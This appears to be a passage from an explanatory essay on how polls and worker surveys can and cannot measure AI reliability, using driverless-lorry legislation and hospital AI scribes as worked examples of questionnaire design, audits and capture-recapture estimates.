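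Campaigners sometimes claim to know what people want without giving any figures. When the bill passed, its author, Assemblymember Ortega, said in a press release from National Nurses United (2026) that "Most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call". This may well be true, and an ordinary poll could test it, but a choice between a nurse and a robot is loaded. A fairer question would ask whether respondents would prefer a nurse who can override the software or one who can't.

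### Acting on what people want

Lawmakers can regulate a technology without proof that it is unreliable, because how much risk people should have to accept, and who should be able to impose it on them, are questions of value. Drivers who share a motorway with a driverless lorry did not choose to take part in a test, so it is reasonable to count their preferences. In FM3's poll, 25% of voters were comfortable sharing the road with driverless vehicles, and 69% were comfortable if a trained operator was on board. For voters who are comfortable only with an operator on board, that comfort is a benefit even if the operator never prevents a crash.

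Distrust also causes practical problems, whether or not it is justified. Suppose a hospital's warning system correctly identifies 80 of every 100 patients who are about to become seriously ill. If nurses distrust it and act on only half of its warnings, it helps only 40 of those patients. A survey that reveals this distrust has found a real problem. The hospital could respond by explaining how the system works or showing nurses its past results, which might achieve much more than improving the model's accuracy.

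Problems arise when a preference depends on a belief about the facts. A voter may want an operator on board only because they believe driverless lorries crash more often than other lorries. If driverless lorries actually crash less often, a law requiring an operator could cause the deaths the voter wanted to prevent. Opponents of AB 33 made a similar argument, pointing out that more than 4,000 people had died on California's roads in 2023 and that AI systems don't drive drunk or fall asleep. Whether the argument is right depends on the vehicles' crash rate, which a poll can't measure.

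Pollsters can at least find out how far a preference depends on such a belief. They could ask whether people would still want an operator if driverless lorries had half as many serious crashes as lorries with drivers. Those who say yes have some other reason, such as jobs or a wish for someone to be responsible. FM3 tested arguments for and against AB 316, and support moved by only a few points. That suggests settled opinions, though people might respond differently to learning the crash rate than to hearing a campaign's arguments.

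A law can also respond to a preference now and require measurement later. AB 2286 and AB 33 would have required the state's vehicle regulator to evaluate how the vehicles performed and recommend whether the legislature should keep the operator rule. Under such a law, voters' unease is a reason to require an operator at first, and the decision to keep that rule depends on evidence about the vehicles.

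### How courts use surveys

American courts regularly accept surveys as evidence of what consumers believe. When a trademark dispute is about whether shoppers confuse two brands, the shoppers' belief is the fact the court needs to establish, and a survey can measure it directly.

When a company sues a competitor for false advertising over a claim that is literally true but possibly misleading, it usually offers a survey to show what message consumers took from the advertisement. It also has to show, with other evidence, that the message is false. Suppose an AI company advertises "answers you can rely on", and a rival claims that this leads people to think the assistant checks its sources. A survey can show whether people think so, but someone has to test the assistant to find out whether it does.

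In her *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, Shari Diamond, a professor of law and psychology, advises judges to ask whether such surveys questioned the right population, used clear and neutral questions, and discouraged guessing. She also recommends a control group when a survey is meant to show that an advertisement caused a belief.

In the example of the AI assistant, the researchers could show the real advertisement to 200 people and a version without the slogan to another 200, chosen at random. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second think that the assistant checks its sources, the slogan accounts for about 25 percentage points. The other 20% would have believed it anyway, perhaps because of what they had heard about AI elsewhere, but without the control group the researchers would have attributed all 45% to the slogan.

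Courts can also test a survey in ways that readers of reports and press releases usually can't, because the other side can examine the questionnaire and the data, hire its own expert to criticise them, and question the person who designed the survey. Judges still admit some flawed surveys but give them little weight. FM3's memo on AB 316 would give an opposing expert more to examine than a statement that "nearly 80 percent" of voters support a bill, because the memo includes the wording of the main question, the dates and the sample size.

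## How can a survey be designed to measure reliability?

Survey designers can avoid many of the faults that an opposing expert could expose in court. They can ask workers to count specific failures of one tool, record how often the workers used it, and check a sample of its output. Hospitals are a good place to try this because many now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Researchers can check a sample of these drafts against recordings of the consultations.

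### A poor question and its repair

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of those users, 32% reported errors "often" or "always". These answers can't be converted into a failure rate, because one doctor might use "often" for one note in ten and another for one in two. Another question used percentages, and 44% of users said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. That is clearer, but the figure covers at least 11 products, and about half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

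A question about a whole year is even vaguer. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey by ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, of 124 healthcare safety and risk leaders. Nearly a third said they had encountered an AI output in the past year they believed was wrong or misleading. The reported figure isn't tied to a particular tool or a number of outputs.

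Suppose a clinic uses an imaginary product called Scribe 4.2. It could repair the usual question like this:

| | Poor question | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How often does AI make mistakes in your notes?" | "In how many of the 18 notes that Scribe 4.2 drafted for you yesterday did you find an error?" |
| Answers | Never, rarely, sometimes, often, always | A number from 0 to 18, or "I didn't check" |
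| Meaning of "error" | Whatever the doctor thinks it means | A drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis that is wrong, invented or missing |

### Building the questionnaire

The clinic should fill in the tool's name and version itself, because doctors may not know them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, many healthcare settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. When Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes for *One note in three*, they could not get a version number for any of them and had to record dates instead. A clinic that cannot get a version number could start a new survey period whenever the vendor announces a change.

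Next, the clinic has to define a failure. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis that is a useful model, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors about four problems for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*: real information that the scribe included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person, omissions, invented information, and bias. They defined an omission as anything the doctor would have put in the note without AI. This definition suits a hospital that wants notes its doctors are happy to sign, but two doctors could judge the same draft differently. A fixed list of items, such as drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses, misses some errors but is easier for someone else to check.

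The time between using an AI system and rating its output should be short. Doctors in the Davis pilot typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, when they could still remember what the patient had said.

The number of uses should come from the tool's logs where possible, because people misreport their own use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), fewer students reported using ChatGPT to draft or edit text than its logs showed.

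The survey should also ask doctors how they found each error and how many drafts they read in full. A report of no errors in 18 drafts is evidence about the scribe only if the doctor checked the drafts carefully rather than signing them unread. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left, so the figure doesn't measure how often users miss failures. Newer models failed less often on a sample of the same requests, but most of their failures would still have been hard to spot from the user's side of the conversation.

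Each question should be neutrally worded and cover one thing. *Surveys in clinical research* recommends 12 to 20 words per question and warns against vague terms and overlapping answers. The survey's title matters too. METR made this point about Anthropic's staff survey, whose title named the safeguards that depended on the result.

| Item | Wording on the form |
|---|---|
| Tool and uses | "Scribe 4.2 drafted 18 notes for you yesterday." |
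| Definition | "An error is a drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis that is wrong, invented or missing." |
| Checking | "How many of the 18 drafts did you read in full?" |
| Failures | "In how many of the 18 drafts did you find an error?" |
| Discovery | "How did you find each error?" (reading the draft, comparing it with the recording, hearing from a colleague or patient, another way) |
| Evidence | "What is the reference number of each note with an error?" |
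| Expectation | "What is the chance that your next draft will contain an error?" |

The last question records a belief, which the clinic can later compare with the measured rate. The answer options could be below 0.01%, 0.01% to under 0.1%, 0.1% to under 1%, 1% to under 10%, 10% or more, and "don't know". If the lowest option were "below 1%", a doctor who expected 90 faulty notes in 10,000 would choose the same answer as one who expected fewer than one.

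A scale that gives this much space to small probabilities can also mislead. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale* warns that people may see a fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 as equal to one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the first prevents ten times as many failures. The clinic could give a random half of the doctors a blank box for a percentage instead of the scale. If the two groups' answers differ greatly, the format is affecting the answers.

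### Diaries and repeated panels

In a diary study, people record events soon after they happen instead of trying to remember them weeks later. In the Davis pilot, which worked much like a diary study, Taylor and colleagues asked 31 doctors to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, but despite reminders, most doctors rated fewer than 20 drafts, and the researchers received 356 ratings instead of 620. If doctors skip their busiest days, when the cases may also be more complicated, the diary will make the scribe look more reliable than it is. To reduce this problem, a clinic could choose a few notes at random and ask only about those.

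In a panel survey, the same doctors answer the same questions repeatedly, for example in the first week of each month, so a change in the results can't come from replacing strict doctors with lenient ones. But frustrated doctors may drop out, and those who stay may check the AI scribe's work less carefully as they come to trust it. Either would make reported errors fall even if the scribe had not improved.

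Adding some new members each month helps detect this. Suppose that, in the same month and with the same version, newcomers report errors in 5% of drafts and long-standing members in 3%. If the two groups do similar work, the long-standing members are probably missing errors or no longer reporting them.

### Correcting the reports with an audit

Even a good questionnaire counts only the errors that workers notice. To estimate the rest, auditors have to check outputs that nobody complained about.

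Suppose the scribe drafts 10,000 notes and doctors flag 300 of them as faulty. Auditors compare all 300 with the recordings and confirm 60%. They also check a random sample of the other 9,700 notes and find that 2% are faulty.

| Notes | Number | Share faulty | Faulty notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 2% | 194 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.7% | 374 |

The failure rate is 374 / 10,000, or about 3.7%. The doctors caught 180 of the 374 faulty notes, so their detection rate was about 48%. Without an audit, the clinic would have counted 300 flags and reported a rate of 3%. That is fairly close, but only because the 120 false alarms partly offset the 194 failures the doctors missed.

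The clinic can then use the audit to interpret later surveys. If doctors flag 250 of the next 10,000 notes and the same shares apply, about 312 notes are faulty (250 × 0.60 / 0.48). But a new version of the scribe could change both shares, so the clinic would need to repeat the audit after each update.

The size of the random sample matters because each unflagged note in it stands for many others. If auditors check 500 unflagged notes and find ten faulty, the estimated failure rate of 2% among unflagged notes has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 4.9%. Checking 2,000 would narrow that range to between 3.1% and 4.3%. Rare failures are harder to measure, since auditors could find no faults in a sample of 500 even if one in every 170 notes were faulty. Workers' reports may be the only practical way to find examples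 of such failures, though they can't provide the rate.

Autonomous systems need the same kind of check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal, because waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough.

The auditors' standards can change the result more than the tool does. Fox and colleagues had an AI model review the same possible errors in 115 scribe notes under two sets of instructions. The share of notes with a confirmed error was 28% when the model was told to reject any criticism that someone could reasonably dispute, and 97% when it was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The clinic therefore needs to write down what counts as a failure before the audit and give auditors and doctors the same definition.

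Auditors also shouldn't know which notes the doctors flagged. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two clinicians reviewed samples of the alleged errors and accepted 45 out of 46 as genuine, including all 13 that the strict AI reviewers had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the errors were real or whether people asked to check an alleged error tend to accept it. Mixing flagged and unflagged notes would help avoid this bias.

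### Estimating failures that nobody saw

When an audit isn't possible, for example because the clinic deletes its recordings, researchers can use the overlap between two separate lists of failures, if they exist, to estimate how many failures are on neither list. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

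Suppose doctors report 120 failures in a survey, the tool's logs reveal 80, and 24 are on both lists. The logs contain 24 of the doctors' 120 failures, or 20%. If the logs also contain 20% of all failures, the total is 80 / 0.20 = 400. The general formula is:

estimated total = failures on first list × failures on second list / failures on both

Together, the lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different failures, so an estimated 224 more are on neither list. With only 24 matches, the estimated total of 400 is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 280 to 500. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a common adjustment for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving a total of 391.

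The method can work well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) used it to estimate how many people died from injuries at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. The estimated total was 171 × 141 / 98 = 246, which implied that 32 deaths were missing from both. Two other registers contained exactly 32 deaths that neither list had. The match was partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and all four could have missed some deaths.

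Capture–recapture depends on four assumptions, and the example of 120, 80 and 24 shows what happens when each fails.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same notes and period | The survey covers March and the logs cover mid-March to mid-April, so only 12 failures match | 800 instead of 400 |
| Every entry is a real failure | 30 of the doctors' 120 reports are false | 400 instead of 300 |
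| Analysts recognise every match | They miss 6 of the 24 matches | 533 instead of 400 |
| Being on one list doesn't affect a failure's chance of being on the other | Obvious failures tend to reach both lists | Too low |

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose there are 400 failures, of which 100 are obvious and 300 are subtle. Doctors report 75% of the obvious ones and 15% of the subtle ones, for a total of 120. The logs reveal 50% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 80. On average, 37.5 obvious failures and 4.5 subtle ones are on both lists, so the overlap is 42. The formula then gives 120 × 80 / 42, or about 229, although the true total is 400. The estimate is too low because obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

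For an AI scribe, a log of doctors' corrections to its drafts would be the most convenient second list, but it would make the estimate too low. A doctor who notices a wrong dose will probably both correct it and report it, and one who misses it will do neither, so the two lists would share too many failures. Pharmacists' queries about prescriptions would be better because they depend on someone else noticing the error. A random audit avoids the problem entirely because how obvious a fault is doesn't affect the note's chance of being sampled.

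Software engineers have had the same difficulty using capture-recapture to estimate how many faults inspectors missed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method's assumptions don't fully hold in software inspections and that it underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

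A bad estimate can also look sound. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping records to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In live tests, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that a third record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were hardly any wider, so an analyst would have had no warning.

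### What recent studies have linked

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared workers' reports of errors in individual AI outputs with error logs or an independent audit of the same outputs. *From authoring to editing* similarly notes that published studies of AI scribes do not measure whether clinicians catch the errors in their notes.

Some studies have part of what such a survey needs. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at a large American hospital system left written comments on 467 of the 50,123 consultations in which they used a scribe, or 0.93%. But 415 of the 470 doctors left no comments, and one doctor left 151, nearly a third of the total. The researchers warn that a note without a comment wasn't necessarily correct, because doctors may fix an error without reporting it. *Feedback by Design* (2026)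 found that some inexperienced chatbot users didn't know they could report errors.

Taylor and colleagues collected doctors' ratings of draft notes and the vendor's record of how much the doctors edited their notes. Doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and, according to the vendor's record, left 15% of a different, larger set of notes unedited. The hospital was still working on comparing the two measures. Edits would still be an imperfect check, because a doctor may rewrite a correct sentence or leave a wrong one alone.

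Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they audited and note that this is close to the 18% from the Davis doctors. But they audited different consultations and may have used different products, so the agreement doesn't show that the doctors noticed most omissions. Comparing doctors' reports with a blind audit of the same notes would show whether they did.

### Cost, privacy and fear of reprisal

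Such a study need not take much time or money. Entering ratings for all 7,545 notes from the Davis pilot, at 38 seconds each, would have taken doctors about 80 hours, and a random sample would take much less. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to audit 565 notes, or less than a dollar each, although people still had to collect the notes and check the AI's judgments. They also found that 115 notes are too few to distinguish between two products whose failure rates differ by ten percentage points.

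Privacy is harder to arrange because auditors need to connect a doctor's report with a particular note and recording, which contain a patient's medical details. The AI audit sent complete transcripts and notes to two outside companies. A clinic that did this with real patients would need data agreements. Fox and colleagues recommend replacing names consistently in both the transcript and the note instead of blanking them out, so that reviewers can still detect an invented name. To protect the doctors' privacy, an outside researcher could hold the list that links reference numbers to names. Removing the links would protect people better, but it would prevent the audit, much as editing made NASA's pilot data less useful.

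Workers may also fear punishment for what they report. To report an error in a note signed last week, a doctor has to admit having missed it. In *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) compared Sweden's national injury register with an insurer's records and used capture–recapture to estimate the share of injuries missing from both. They estimated 15.0% for workers in secure jobs and 22.6% for those in insecure, low-paid ones. The study didn't measure fear, but it cites interviews in which insecure workers named reprisal as a main reason for accepting injuries and unsafe conditions.

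If reports of AI errors followed the same pattern, a department with less secure staff would seem to have a better tool than it does. Employers can reduce the problem by promising not to use the answers in performance reviews and by publishing results only for large groups. They also shouldn't rank workers by how many errors the audit shows they missed, because workers who expect that will flag almost everything to protect themselves, which raises the detection rate but makes the flags useless.

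### Questions to ask about a poll

Most readers will never design a survey, but they can put these questions to any poll that someone cites as evidence of how well AI works:

- Which system and version did respondents use, and when?
- How many times did they use it?
- What counted as a failure?
- Did they report events they had seen, or give an opinion or a guess?
- Could they have noticed a failure if there was one?
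- Did anyone check their reports, and also a random sample of outputs that nobody reported?
- How did the pollster find respondents, and what might they gain or lose by their answers?
- Would the result have been much different if the system were twice as reliable?
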